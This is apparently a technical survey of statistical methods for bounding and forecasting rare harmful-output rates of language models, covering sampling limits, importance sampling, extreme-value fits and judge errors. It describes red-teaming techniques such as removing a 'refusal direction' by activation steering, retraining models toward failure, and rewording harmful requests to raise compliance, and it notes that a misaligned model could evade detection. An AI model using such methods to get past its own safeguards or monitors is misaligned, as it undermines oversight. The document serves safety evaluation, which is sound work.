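*A very short proof of the subgaussian convex-order comparison theorem* (Song and Talagrand, 2026) derives the convex version from Talagrand's original theorem. The proof takes many independent copies of X and of G and averages the convex function f over each set of copies. The points where this average is at most E[f(G)] plus a small margin form a convex set. This set has high Gaussian probability because, by the law of large numbers, the Gaussian average is almost certainly close to E[f(G)]. The original theorem then implies that the copies of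 X fall in a constant multiple L of the set at least half the time. The average of f(X/L) over the copies is also close to its expectation, so E[f(X/L)] can't exceed E[f(G)]. The argument works because L doesn't depend on the dimension, which grows with the number of copies.

The best constant is known only for a single score. Davis and Power (2026), in *The sharp one-dimensional convex sub-Gaussian comparison constant*, found that it is about 2.31 if sub-Gaussian means P(|X| > x) ≤ 2exp(−x²/2). Yihan Zhang (2026), in *Sharp One-Dimensional Sub-Gaussian Comparison in Convex Order*, proved that it is √(π/2), or about 1.25, under the stricter definition through the moment generating function. For heavier tails, where the sub-Gaussian condition with parameter σ holds only for |λ| ≤ 1/α, Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *Convex Order Comparisons for Sub-Gamma Random Variables*, show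 that the score is comparable to a Laplace variable (density exp(−|x|)/2) multiplied by the larger of σ and α.

None of these constants gives a numerical limit for a whole family of prompts. Davis and Power leave the case of two or more dimensions open. Someone who needs a numerical limit can use Dudley's bound, which has an explicit constant.

### Lower bounds and independent redraws

Sudakov's lower bound identifies Gaussian families whose expected supremum cannot be small. It states that E[sup Gₜ] is at least a constant times ε√(log N(ε)) for every ε (Chen and Jin, 2020, *Random Processes and Chaining*).

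To prove it, we choose as many members as possible that are all more than ε apart. They form a net of radius ε, because otherwise we could add another member, so there are at least N(ε) of them. We then compare them with independent normal variables of variance ε²/2, whose mean squared differences are ε². By the Sudakov–Fernique inequality, the expected supremum is at least ε/√2 times the expected maximum of N(ε) independent standard normal variables. Applying this comparison to Brownian motion at times 0, 1/2 and 1 gives a lower bound of 0.42, about half the true expected supremum over [0, 1].

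For n independent redraws with normal scores of standard deviation σ, every pair is √2σ apart. A net with a smaller radius must contain all n redraws, so there are no useful intermediate scales. Dudley's bound is 8σ√(log n), which is 5.7 times the direct bound σ√(2 log n). For a million redraws, Dudley's bound is 29.7σ and the direct bound is 5.3σ. The comparison behind Sudakov's bound gives the exact expected maximum, 4.9σ, so chaining cannot improve on it.

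Even when all the redraws answer the same prompt, their scores are far apart because each redraw uses fresh random numbers. Scores for similar prompts answered in separate sessions are far apart for the same reason. Chaining can help only with quantities that share their randomness, such as outputs generated from the same seed or errors calculated from the same test sample.

### Heavy-tailed differences

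Zhang and colleagues extend Dudley's bound to differences with tail exponent a below 1. If the sub-Weibull norm of Xₜ − Xₛ is at most C·d(s, t), then

E[sup Xₜ] ≤ 4C·Kₐ ∫₀^∞ (log N(ε))^(1/a) dε.

The proof uses the same chain of nets and applies their inequality for heavy-tailed maxima at each level. The constant Kₐ depends only on a and is about 5 for a = 1/2.

With the covering numbers of Brownian motion and a = 1/2, the integral rises from 0.97 to 5.8 and, for C = 1, the bound rises from 5.5 to about 117. A fine net therefore adds much more to the bound when the tails are heavy, even for the same family.

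### Rewording a prompt

To apply a net to prompts, a tester might group them by meaning, test one wording from each group and allow for a small error within the group. A single net would be enough if the per-prompt failure probability θ changed little between paraphrases, because θ isn't random once the prompt is fixed.

Angell and colleagues tested this with 309 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each request in 25 non-adversarial ways. They then estimated θ for every version by importance sampling, which draws from a less safe model and reweights the results. Their examples include a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender and one about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

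| Request | Model | θ, original wording | θ, worst of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10^-12 | 0.0015 |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 0.0014 |
| Gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| Xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^-7 | 0.19 |
| Xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 0.28 |
| Xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 0.45 |

In the first row, θ rises by a factor of 300 million. That factor is uncertain, because ordinary sampling with 10,000 outputs can't check an estimate as small as 5 × 10^-12. The high estimates have better support, because harmful outputs appeared after fewer draws when Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the rewrites with the highest estimates. The table shows the worst of 25 rewrites, so a typical rewrite would change θ less. The rewrites are also only roughly equivalent, and some replace the key verb with a stronger one.

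A claim about every paraphrase depends on the worst one, and prompts with similar meanings can have very different values of θ. If the tester represents the xenophobia request by its original wording, the allowance for error within the group must be at least 0.19 for Phi-4. The upper limit on θ for the group is then at least 19%, even if the measured θ for the original wording is below one in a million.

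The tester could instead define the distance between two prompts as the difference between their values of θ. The theorems would then apply, but finding a net would require knowing θ for prompts that nobody has tested.

Pass/fail scores also make chaining harder, even with shared randomness. If two such scores disagree with probability q, the sub-Gaussian norm of their difference (the norm with exponent a = 2) is 1/√(log(1 + 1/q)). This norm is 0.27 when q is one in a million, and it falls to 0.1 only when q is about 4 × 10^-44.

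### Where the differences are provably small

Thresholds form an infinite family that is easy to handle. Suppose a tester scores n independent outputs and reports, for every possible threshold, the share of outputs that score above it. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with the constant that Massart proved, the chance that any of these shares is wrong by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²), the same bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single threshold. With 10,000 outputs, all the shares are within 1.6 percentage points of the truth with 99% confidence. This works because all the shares come from the same sample and can only fall as the threshold rises. However, an error of 1.6 points is far too large for measuring rare failures.

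A finite net can also cover a range of temperatures. A model computes a number called a logit for each possible token, divides it by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities. If the logits at each step span a range of at most B, changing the reciprocal of the temperature by h changes the log-probability of an output of L tokens by at most LBh. For L = 100 and B = 20, changing the reciprocal by 0.00035 can at most double the probability of any output, and so at most double θ. A net of about 620 temperatures therefore covers the range from 0.7 to 1. If θ is at most p at each of them, it is at most 2p throughout the range. The argument fails if the software discards unlikely tokens, because a small change in temperature can then raise a token's probability abruptly from zero.

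For inputs made of continuous numbers, such as images, an operator can enforce smoothness by adding random noise before the model processes the input. This is randomised smoothing. Let the noise be normal with standard deviation τ in every coordinate, and let θ̄(x) be the failure probability at input x averaged over the noise. Then for any inputs x and y,

Φ⁻¹(θ̄(y)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(θ̄(x)) + |x − y|/τ,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and |x − y| is the ordinary distance. To see why, fix θ̄(x) and ask which failures would make θ̄(y) largest. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, they are at the points where noise around y is most likely relative to noise around x. These points fill a half-space on the side of y, and its probabilities under the two noise distributions give the formula.

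The inequality holds however abruptly θ changes. If θ̄(x) is one in a million, then θ̄ is at most 1.6 in a million at a distance of τ/10 from x, 87 in a million at τ, and about 3,000 in a million at 2τ. Smoothing therefore extends a test's result only to a small neighbourhood of the tested input, and covering every possible image with such neighbourhoods would take far too many tests.

Text needs a different kind of noise because tokens are discrete. Suppose the operator independently hides each token with probability q. If two prompts of the same length differ in r tokens, they become identical whenever the noise hides all r of them, so their smoothed failure probabilities differ by at most 1 − q^r. At q = 0.9, which would make most prompts useless, changing one token can still alter the smoothed failure probability by up to 0.1. With either kind of noise, the guarantee covers only a system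 that also adds the noise in deployment.

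## Establishing the single-output bound by testing

The bound np is only as good as the upper limit on p used to compute it. Nobody can derive such a limit from a model's weights, so testers sample outputs, count the failures and turn the count into an upper limit. To show that p is as small as a large deployment requires, they need an enormous number of outputs. Several recent methods need far fewer, but they give estimates rather than upper limits.

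### No failures in m tests

Suppose a tester draws m outputs independently, each for a new prompt from the deployment stream, and finds no failures. This happens with probability (1−p)^m. Even a bad model passes occasionally, so the tester has to decide how unlikely a clean result must be before ruling out a value of p. With the usual choice of 5%, the largest p that remains solves (1−p)^m = 0.05, which gives

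p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

The 3 is −log(0.05), or 2.996. A thousand clean tests give a limit of 3/1000, or 0.3%. If p is above the limit, a clean result has a probability below 5%. "95% confidence" therefore means that a tester who follows this rule will claim too low a limit in fewer than 5% of rounds of testing.

The Clopper–Pearson method extends the rule to tests with failures. After x failures, the upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of x or fewer failures is 5%. A two-sided interval allows an error of 2.5% at each end. For large m and few failures, the limits are as follows.

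| Failures in m tests | 95% upper limit | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/m | 0 to 3.7/m |
| 1 | 4.7/m | 0.03/m to 5.6/m |
| 4 | 9.2/m | 1.1/m to 10.2/m |
| 10 | 17.0/m | 4.8/m to 18.4/m |

Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which is stricter than a safety claim needs. In one experiment they found no failures and an upper limit of 0.264, which corresponds to twelve responses. The one-sided limit for twelve responses without a failure is 0.221. The lower end of the interval is zero, which can't exceed the true failure rate, so reserving 2.5% for that error raises the upper limit unnecessarily.

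The tester must fix m in advance and report every test. Suppose p is exactly at the limit of 3/m, so that a batch of m outputs is clean 5% of the time. A tester who runs up to twenty batches and reports only a clean one has a 64% chance of finding one. The same is true of a developer who retrains the model after each failed test and tests it again, if the retraining doesn't lower p.

### The cost of a claim about a million outputs

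To keep the risk of any failure in a million outputs to 1%, the δ/n rule requires p ≤ 10^-8. Setting 3/m = 10^-8 gives m = 300 million, the number of outputs the tester must check without finding a failure to establish this bound at 95% confidence. If one output fails, the tester needs 474 million. In general, a test with no failures requires 3n/δ outputs, which for δ = 1% is 300 times the n outputs the claim covers.

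ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 would have supplied 300 million outputs in about three hours, but supporting a claim about one day of that traffic would have taken 300 days of clean outputs.

To be likely to pass the test, the model also has to be much safer than the claimed bound. If p is exactly 10^-8, a test of 300 million outputs contains three failures on average and has only a 5% chance of containing none. For a 90% chance of no failures, the model needs a p of about 3.5 × 10^-10, nearly thirty times lower.

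The final statement contains two percentages, as in "With 95% confidence, the chance of any failure in the next million outputs is at most 1%." The 95% describes how reliable the test procedure is, and the 1% describes the future outputs. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only increases m from 300 million to 691 million, because m is proportional to −log(1 − confidence). Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% at 95% confidence increases m to three billion.

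A clean test does not mean there is a 95% probability that p is below the limit. Suppose every model a developer tests has p = 2 × 10^-8. Only about one test in 400 comes out clean, but each clean test leads the developer to claim a risk of at most 1% when the true risk is 2%, so every claim the developer makes is wrong. Calculating the probability that p is below the limit for a particular model would require an assumption about how common bad models are.

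### A comparison that needs no distribution

Another approach uses the scores directly. Suppose m test scores and n future scores are exchangeable and no two are equal. The highest of all m + n scores is then equally likely to be in any position, so it falls among the future scores with probability

n/(m+n).

If the test and the deployment each have a million outputs, there is a 50% chance that deployment will produce an output worse than any seen in testing. With a thousand test outputs and a million in deployment, the chance is 99.9%. Reducing it to 1% for a deployment of that size takes 99 million test outputs.

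This result holds for any distribution of scores, including one with a very heavy tail, and the scores don't need to be independent. Judges that use a few fixed values produce ties, but n/(m+n) is still an upper limit on the probability that some future score is strictly higher than every test score, because the argument above applies once ties are broken at random.

The result also limits the chance of false reassurance, in which the test is clean but a later output fails. This can happen only if the highest score is among the n future outputs, which has probability at most n/(m+n), or 0.33% when m is 300 times n. If the outputs are also independent, the bound falls to 0.12%.

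However, n/(m+n) is an average over all possible test results. With 99 million independent test scores, the chance of a new record in the next million is 1% on average, but in 37% of such tests the highest score happens to be low enough that the chance is above 1%. The formula also doesn't show how far a new record might exceed the old one, and staying below the old record doesn't help much if that output was already a failure. If the stream of prompts changes or an attacker adapts, the scores are no longer exchangeable and the formula gives no limit.

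### Many draws on few prompts

Testers often draw many outputs from each of a small number of prompts. If they sample K random prompts r times each, they have m = Kr outputs, but the limit on p is about 3/K, not 3/m.

To prove this, let θ be the failure probability of a random prompt. All r of its outputs are harmless with probability E[(1−θ)^r], which is at most E[1−θ] = 1−p. The whole test is therefore clean with probability at most (1−p)^K, and the earlier argument gives a limit of about 3/K. We can't do better without more information, because if a share p of prompts always fail and the rest never do, a second output from the same prompt tells us nothing new.

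For example, Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 outputs for each of 313 harmful requests, for a total of 3.13 million outputs. If all of them had been harmless, the formula 3/m would have given a limit of one in a million. The correct limit would have been about 1%, and only if the requests were a random sample of those that users send.

Repeated draws do count in full towards a claim about the listed prompts. If the average of θ over the K prompts is θ̄, the test is clean with probability at most exp(−mθ̄), so a clean test bounds θ̄ by 3/m. Other prompts can have much higher rates. Angell and colleagues drew 100 outputs per request from Llama-3.1-8B and got at least one harmful output on 11% of 100 requests. The share rose to 61% when they replaced each request with the worst of its 25 rewrites.

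When there are some failures, the correlation ρ between draws on the same prompt shows how much the extra draws add. For estimating p, r draws on one prompt give as much information as r/(1+(r−1)ρ) draws on separate prompts. At ρ = 0.5, which is within the range Bay and Yearick found for correct answers to mathematics problems, a hundred draws on one prompt give about as much information as two draws on separate prompts.

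### Importance sampling

To estimate a failure probability to within about 10%, ordinary sampling needs about a hundred failures. That takes a million outputs when the probability is 10^-4 and 10^11 when it is 10^-9. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the sample, then corrects the estimate to account for this. For one prompt, it works as follows.

1. Alter the model so that it fails more often.
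2. Draw N outputs from the altered model and judge each one.
3. For each failure x, compute the weight P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the probability of that output under the original model and Q(x) is its probability under the altered model. Each is a product of token probabilities.
4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by N.

The average of this estimate is exactly θ, because each failure x contributes Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = P(x). This requires only that the altered model give a positive probability to every failure the original model can produce.

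Suppose the original model can fail in two ways. It complies at once with probability 2 × 10^-5, and it refuses and then complies anyway with probability 8 × 10^-5, so its total failure probability is θ = 10^-4. An altered model fails in these ways with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. Each failure's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, which is 0.0002 in both cases. In 500 draws from the altered model, we expect 250 failures, which give an estimate of 250 × 0.0002/500 = 10^-4, with a standard error of about 4.5%. Ordinary sampling with 500 draws would find no failures 95% of the time.

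Angell and colleagues altered their models through activation steering. They averaged a model's internal activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Partly removing this direction from the activations makes the model less likely to refuse. Too much steering would produce failures that the original model would hardly ever write in that form, so they kept the altered model close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities and switching back to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings on 10% of the requests, then used the same altered model for every request.

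Tests of the method covered five models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters (two Llama models, Phi-4, an Olmo and a Qwen). They used up to 1,000 draws per request and compared the results with 10,000 ordinary draws. Tests on two of the models also estimated rates of sycophancy and hallucination. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities near 10^-4. Steering requires the model's weights, so an outside tester who can only send prompts can't use this method.

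The comparison covers only measured failure rates of 10^-4 or higher, because 10,000 draws cannot show a smaller nonzero rate and Angell and colleagues left out requests on which ordinary sampling found no failures. A reference value of 10^-4 comes from a single failure, and its two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4.

### Failures the altered model does not produce

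Now suppose that steering makes the model comply at once with probability 0.5, but reduces the probability of the other kind of failure, in which the model refuses first, to 10^-9. Half of the draws are failures, each with a weight of 0.00004, so the estimate is 2 × 10^-5, which is five times too low. Nothing in the data shows the error, because the failures are plentiful and their weights are all equal.

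The estimate is still correct on average, but only because of an event the tester will almost certainly never see. An output that refuses and then complies has a weight of 80,000, so one such output among 500 draws would make the estimated "probability" about 160. Such an output appears in about one run in two million.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, analyse this problem through the variance of the estimate. If the altered model fails with probability r, the squared relative standard error is

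(1 − r + V)/(rN),

where V measures how unevenly the altered model has raised the probabilities of different failures. It is the variance of the weights among the altered model's failures, divided by their squared mean. A tester can estimate V from the observed weights, but the outputs that contribute most to V are the ones the altered model rarely produces. As Yang and colleagues point out, even weights in a sample therefore do not prove that the altered model covers all the failures.

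Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) show the effect experimentally in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They set up two methods, one from Angell and colleagues, to find very toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted as failures. When they reused the same samples with the lower threshold, the estimates were 16% to 61% too low, and the error grew as the threshold fell.

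A tester can prevent extreme weights by drawing half of the outputs from the original model and computing each weight against the equal mixture of the two models, which keeps every weight at or below 2. But the original model still produces the missing kind of failure at its natural rate, so the tester finds it no faster than with ordinary sampling. No altered model can avoid this limitation, because making some outputs more likely makes others less likely, and if the failures are among those others, the altered model is worse than ordinary sampling. So importance sampling can't replace the 300 million clean tests unless the tester has a separate argument that the altered model covers every important way to fail.

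### Other estimators for rare failures

Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, trains the altered model instead of steering it. The training needs no examples of failures. It uses a smoother quantity that tends to rise as failures become more likely, such as the probability of a forbidden word at each step. It also penalizes moving too far from the original model, and this penalty becomes stronger when the observed weights become too uneven.

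They tested it on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, mainly by estimating the probability that a given token appears in a short text. For tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. With 128 draws per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error across runs averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, for events with probabilities below 10^-7. That error is small for such rare events, but an estimate of 10^-9 would not reliably show that p is below 10^-8.

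The reference values in this study came from a shortcut that works when a failure is the appearance of one particular token. The tester generates ordinary outputs and, for each one, adds up the probabilities the model gives that token at every step until it appears. The expected value of this sum is exactly the failure probability. Every output contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears. For the rarest tokens tested on GPT-2, the relative standard error was 0.74%. The shortcut is rarely available because most harms cannot be reduced to the appearance of one token.

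Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. Their weighted ensemble method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies responses in sparse groups and deletes some in crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. For instance, if one response in a hundred looks dangerous, the method might replace it with 25 copies of weight 0.0004 each, which add up to the original weight of 0.01. The copies then continue independently. The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the responses that end in failure, and it is correct on average however the groups are formed.

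The method still depends on good groups. On one toxic-story prompt with a failure probability of about 1.2 × 10^-5, random groups gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Groups based first on the model's internal activations and later on the toxicity score gave average estimates within about 5% of the reference, although the spread between runs was larger than the estimate. The best grouping was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. The method's main advantage was in the experiment with the wider definition, where the versions that used activations gave estimates within 3% of the reference. The method can still miss failures in a given run because it may delete a harmless-looking beginning that would have led to one.

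In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a Markov chain, a sequence in which each output is a modification of the previous one. They cut an output at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a random rule that favours extreme scores. They repeat this with several strengths of this bias and combine the results to recover the original probabilities. Because the original model writes each ending, its token probabilities cancel out of the rule, and the basic method doesn't need the weights. But it needs a graded score, because pass/fail results can't guide the chain until it reaches a failure.

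Dorman and colleagues tried this on a small model trained on children's stories and measured readability and log-probability, not harm. The method reached scores far beyond those found in 4.2 million ordinary outputs. But when they doubled the length of the chains, some estimates for extreme scores changed by nearly their own size. Yang and colleagues also tried the method on events with known probabilities, and it found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10^-5.

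| Method | Source of the outputs | Smallest independently checked probability | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Steered model | 10^-4 | Weights |
| Iterative unalignment | Retrained model | 10^-9, for single tokens | Weights |
| Weighted ensemble | Original model | About 10^-5 | Activations, or scores of unfinished responses |
| Markov chain | Original model | None for the most extreme scores | Ability to continue a partial response |

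All four estimate θ for a fixed prompt. Wu and Hilton, whose work Liu and colleagues summarise, vary the prompt instead. They estimate the probability that a random prompt makes a particular token the model's most likely next token. To do this, they search for prompts that give the token a high score, then correct for the search. This probability is closer to p because it averages over prompts, but it leaves out the randomness of sampling and covers only one token of output.

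### What a "sound" lower bound proves

Nazeri and colleagues compute what they call sound bounds by adding up probabilities rather than by using statistics. A program explores the tree of possible responses, starting with branches that seem likely to be harmful. When a partial response is already harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the program adds the probability of the whole branch to a running total. This total never exceeds θ, however badly the search goes, so the bound requires no confidence level.

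In one experiment, researchers asked Phi-4 for the ingredients of nitroglycerin, sampling at temperature 1.0 from the 20 most probable tokens at each step. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the program proved that θ is at least 3 × 10^-14. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no failures and gave an upper limit of 0.28, so θ could be anywhere between those two values.

Such a bound applies to one prompt, one set of sampling settings and one definition of harm. Here, a response counted as harmful if it contained "nitric acid", "sulfuric acid" or "acetic acid" (the acid in vinegar). The proof that θ is at least 3 × 10^-14 is therefore about responses that contain these phrases, whether or not they would help anyone.

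A lower bound on harm can refute a safety claim but can't support one. For a similar prompt given to Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 1.0, the program proved that θ is at least 4 × 10^-7. This rules out any claim that θ is below 10^-8 and means that a million independent attempts on that prompt would produce a flagged response with probability at least 33%. However, a tiny lower bound may only mean that the search missed other flagged responses. It also gives only a weak bound on p. If the prompt makes up one in a million of those users send, p is at least 4 × 10^-13.

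The same tree could in principle give an upper bound: one minus the total probability of the complete responses the program has found harmless. Proving that θ is below 10^-8 would require those responses to cover all but 10^-8 of the probability. This might be possible for a model that only answers "yes" or "no". But if a model writes 100 tokens and gives each one a probability of about one half, a single response has a probability of about 10^-30, and no program could check enough of them.

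### Mistakes by the judge

All of these methods count only the failures that the judge flags. Suppose the judge catches a share s of the real failures and raises no false alarms. Then the probability that none of m outputs is flagged is (1−sp)^m, and the upper limit on p becomes 3/(sm). With s = 0.8, the number of tests needed rises from 300 million to 375 million.

The tester can measure s on known failures. If the judge catches all of 300 independent examples, s is at least 99% with 95% confidence. The limits on s and sp can each be wrong 5% of the time, so the union bound guarantees only 90% confidence in the combined claim. The known failures must also resemble the unknown ones. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection.

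False alarms raise the upper limit on p that a test can establish. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 and p is 10^-8, a test of 300 million outputs produces about 30,000 flags, of which about three are real. Counting every flag as a failure gives a valid limit, but one that can't fall much below one in 10,000. To reach 10^-8, people or a better judge would have to review all the flags without dismissing a real failure.

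At a fixed threshold, the share of flags that are mistakes doesn't depend on the number of outputs, but the chance that the highest-scoring output is a mistake can depend strongly on that number. Suppose the judge's scores normally match the true harm, which has a standard normal distribution, but one output in 100,000 gets 10 extra points by mistake. Among a thousand outputs, the highest score is a mistake about 1% of the time. Among 100,000 it is a mistake 63% of the time, and among a million it nearly always is, because the highest correct score is only about 4.9. Whenever the judge's errors have a heavier tail than the harm itself, the highest of n scores mostly measures the judge's error when n is large.

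Reading the highest-scoring outputs will expose these mistakes, but it won't find failures the judge scored too low. To catch those, someone has to read a random sample of the outputs the judge passed, and the 3/m rule applies again. A team that reads 3,000 of them and finds no failures has shown, with 95% confidence, only that at most one in a thousand of the passed outputs is a failure.

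## Forecasting a larger deployment from a small test

A thousand clean tests limit p to 0.3%, which is too loose to be useful for a deployment that will receive millions of prompts. A developer who can't collect hundreds of millions of test outputs can instead fit a curve to the highest values in the test and extend it to rarer values. This gives a forecast rather than a bound, because the data can't guarantee that the curve continues in the same way.

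### Three limit laws for the maximum

Extreme value theory is the usual framework for extrapolating beyond the observed data, as *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025) explains. Its central theorem does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages. Let Mₙ be the maximum of n independent scores from one distribution. Suppose that for some constants cₙ > 0 and dₙ, the distribution of (Mₙ − dₙ)/cₙ approaches a limit as n grows, and that this limit is not a single fixed value. Then, up to a shift and a change of scale, the limit must be

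G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

for some number ξ, called the tail index. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)).

- If ξ = 0, the limit is the Gumbel law. Normal and exponential tails lead to it, and so does exp(−√t).
- If ξ > 0, the limit is the Fréchet law, which comes from power-law tails. The tail t^(−2) has ξ = 1/2.
- If ξ < 0, the limit is the reversed Weibull law, which requires a ceiling on the scores. Uniform scores have ξ = −1.

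No other limits are possible because the maximum of kn scores is the largest of k maxima, each taken over a separate group of n scores. G raised to the power k must therefore equal G, apart from a shift and a change of scale, and only these three families have that property.

The theorem requires independent scores, although the extremal index extends it to many stationary sequences. It also requires that a limit exist. A judge with five possible scores doesn't meet this condition, because the highest score among many outputs is almost always the top possible score.

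The limit law alone doesn't give a level for the worst output. The earlier comparison used tails that put 1% of outputs above 3. For the three that lead to the Gumbel law, the level that the worst of a million outputs exceeds with 1% probability ranged from 6 to 48. These levels differ because the tails have different cₙ and dₙ, which the analyst has to estimate. The theorem also doesn't establish how large n must be for the limit to be accurate.

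### Peaks over a threshold

The peaks-over-threshold method estimates the tail from all the scores above a high threshold u, not just from the maximum. Under the same conditions as the theorem, the amounts by which scores exceed u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(S > u + y) ≈ P(S > u)·(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The analyst chooses a threshold u, fits a generalized Pareto distribution with shape ξ and scale σ to the excesses over u, and multiplies the fitted tail probability by the share of scores above u. When ξ = 0, the fitted probability that an excess is larger than y is exp(−y/σ).

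Small errors in ξ greatly affect the forecast. Suppose 1% of outputs score above u. The table gives the score levels that outputs exceed with two much smaller probabilities. One is 10^-8 per output, which corresponds to a 1% risk that at least one of a million outputs exceeds the level.

| Tail index ξ | Level that one output in 10^6 exceeds | Level that one output in 10^8 exceeds |
|---|---|---|
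| −0.2 | u + 4.2σ | u + 4.7σ |
| −0.1 | u + 6.0σ | u + 7.5σ |
| 0 | u + 9.2σ | u + 13.8σ |
| 0.1 | u + 15.1σ | u + 29.8σ |
| 0.2 | u + 26.5σ | u + 74.2σ |

With 100 scores above u, the standard error of the usual estimate of ξ is about 0.1 when ξ is near 0. A test of 10,000 outputs is therefore too small to distinguish neighbouring rows reliably, even though the distance above u in the last column can more than double from one row to the next.

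*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how such estimates go wrong on language models. Zhou scored the toxicity of text from four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot's fits had passed a goodness-of-fit test, so the test did not reveal the problem. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models requires at least 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model.

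The scale of the scores caused a second error. The toxicity scores were probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, yet the estimates of ξ were between 0.9 and 1.2, indicating a very heavy tail. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds and used a higher threshold, the estimates lay between −0.18 and 0. Each model's estimate also varied with the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19. For another score, based on how improbable the text was under a second model, the generalised Pareto distribution failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model. The study covers only one set of prompts, but its scores are typical of those an evaluator would use.

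Fitting a tail may take more data than counting failures. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) compared the two on simulated data in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*. When they assumed the right simple family, such as the normal or exponential, the number of samples needed to estimate a probability p grew only with the square of log(1/p). But when they fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, even to data drawn from one, they needed more samples than counting did for probabilities of about one in a million or higher. For a slightly different heavy-tailed distribution, a billion samples were not enough to estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 10%.

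These results are for positive ξ and an accuracy of 10%, whereas a safety forecast may only need the right order of magnitude. However, the choice of distribution family can cause errors much larger than an order of magnitude. Ahn and colleagues describe data with mean 10 and variance 2, where a normal fit gives a probability of 4.2 × 10^-6 of exceeding 16.3. A generalised Pareto fit to the same data gives a probability about a thousand times higher.

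### The method of Jones and colleagues

Jones and colleagues extrapolate over prompts rather than outputs. Their method uses the failure probability θ of each test prompt, which is informative even if no sampled output failed.

1. Estimate θ for each of m test prompts, by repeated sampling or importance sampling.
2. Transform each value to z = −log(−log θ). This preserves the order of the prompts and removes the limits at 0 and 1.
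3. Rank the prompts and give the i-th highest a survival probability of i/(m+1), which estimates the share of all prompts with a higher z.
4. Take the ten highest prompts and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the survival probability as a function of z, by least squares.
5. Find the z at which the line reaches log(1/n), and convert it back with θ = exp(−e^(−z)). The result, Q(n), is the forecast of the θ that one prompt in n exceeds.

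The formula in step 3 comes from *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which found that it matches the original paper's plot.

Here is an invented test of 999 prompts, for which i/(m+1) is i/1000.

| Rank i | θ | z | log(i/1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 10^-4 | −1.96 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 3 × 10^-4 | −2.09 | −6.21 |
| 3 | 2 × 10^-4 | −2.14 | −5.81 |
| 4 | 1 × 10^-4 | −2.22 | −5.52 |
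| 5 | 7 × 10^-5 | −2.26 | −5.30 |
| 6 | 5 × 10^-5 | −2.29 | −5.12 |
| 7 | 3 × 10^-5 | −2.34 | −4.96 |
| 8 | 2 × 10^-5 | −2.38 | −4.83 |
| 9 | 1.5 × 10^-5 | −2.41 | −4.71 |
| 10 | 1 × 10^-5 | −2.44 | −4.61 |

The fitted line is log(survival) = −16.18 − 4.78z. For n = 100,000, log(1/n) is −11.51, so z = −(16.18 − 11.51)/4.78 = −0.976 and θ = 0.07. The worst tested prompt fails less than once in a thousand attempts, but the forecast is that one prompt in 100,000 fails more than 7% of the time. (The formula that Jones and colleagues print for this step has the wrong sign on the intercept. Here it would give 99.7%.)

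Fitting a straight line means assuming that z has an exponential tail, which is the peaks-over-threshold method with ξ fixed at 0. Jones and colleagues motivate this by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. They also appeal to the generality of the Gumbel law, but that law doesn't guarantee a line that stays straight over several orders of magnitude. If z were normally distributed, for example, its maximum would follow the Gumbel law in the limit, yet the logarithm of its survival probability would keep bending downwards.

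### Three forecasts from one line

Jones and colleagues use the fitted tail to forecast three quantities.

*Worst-query risk* is the largest θ among n prompts, and they forecast it by Q(n). In the example, that is 7% for 100,000 prompts.

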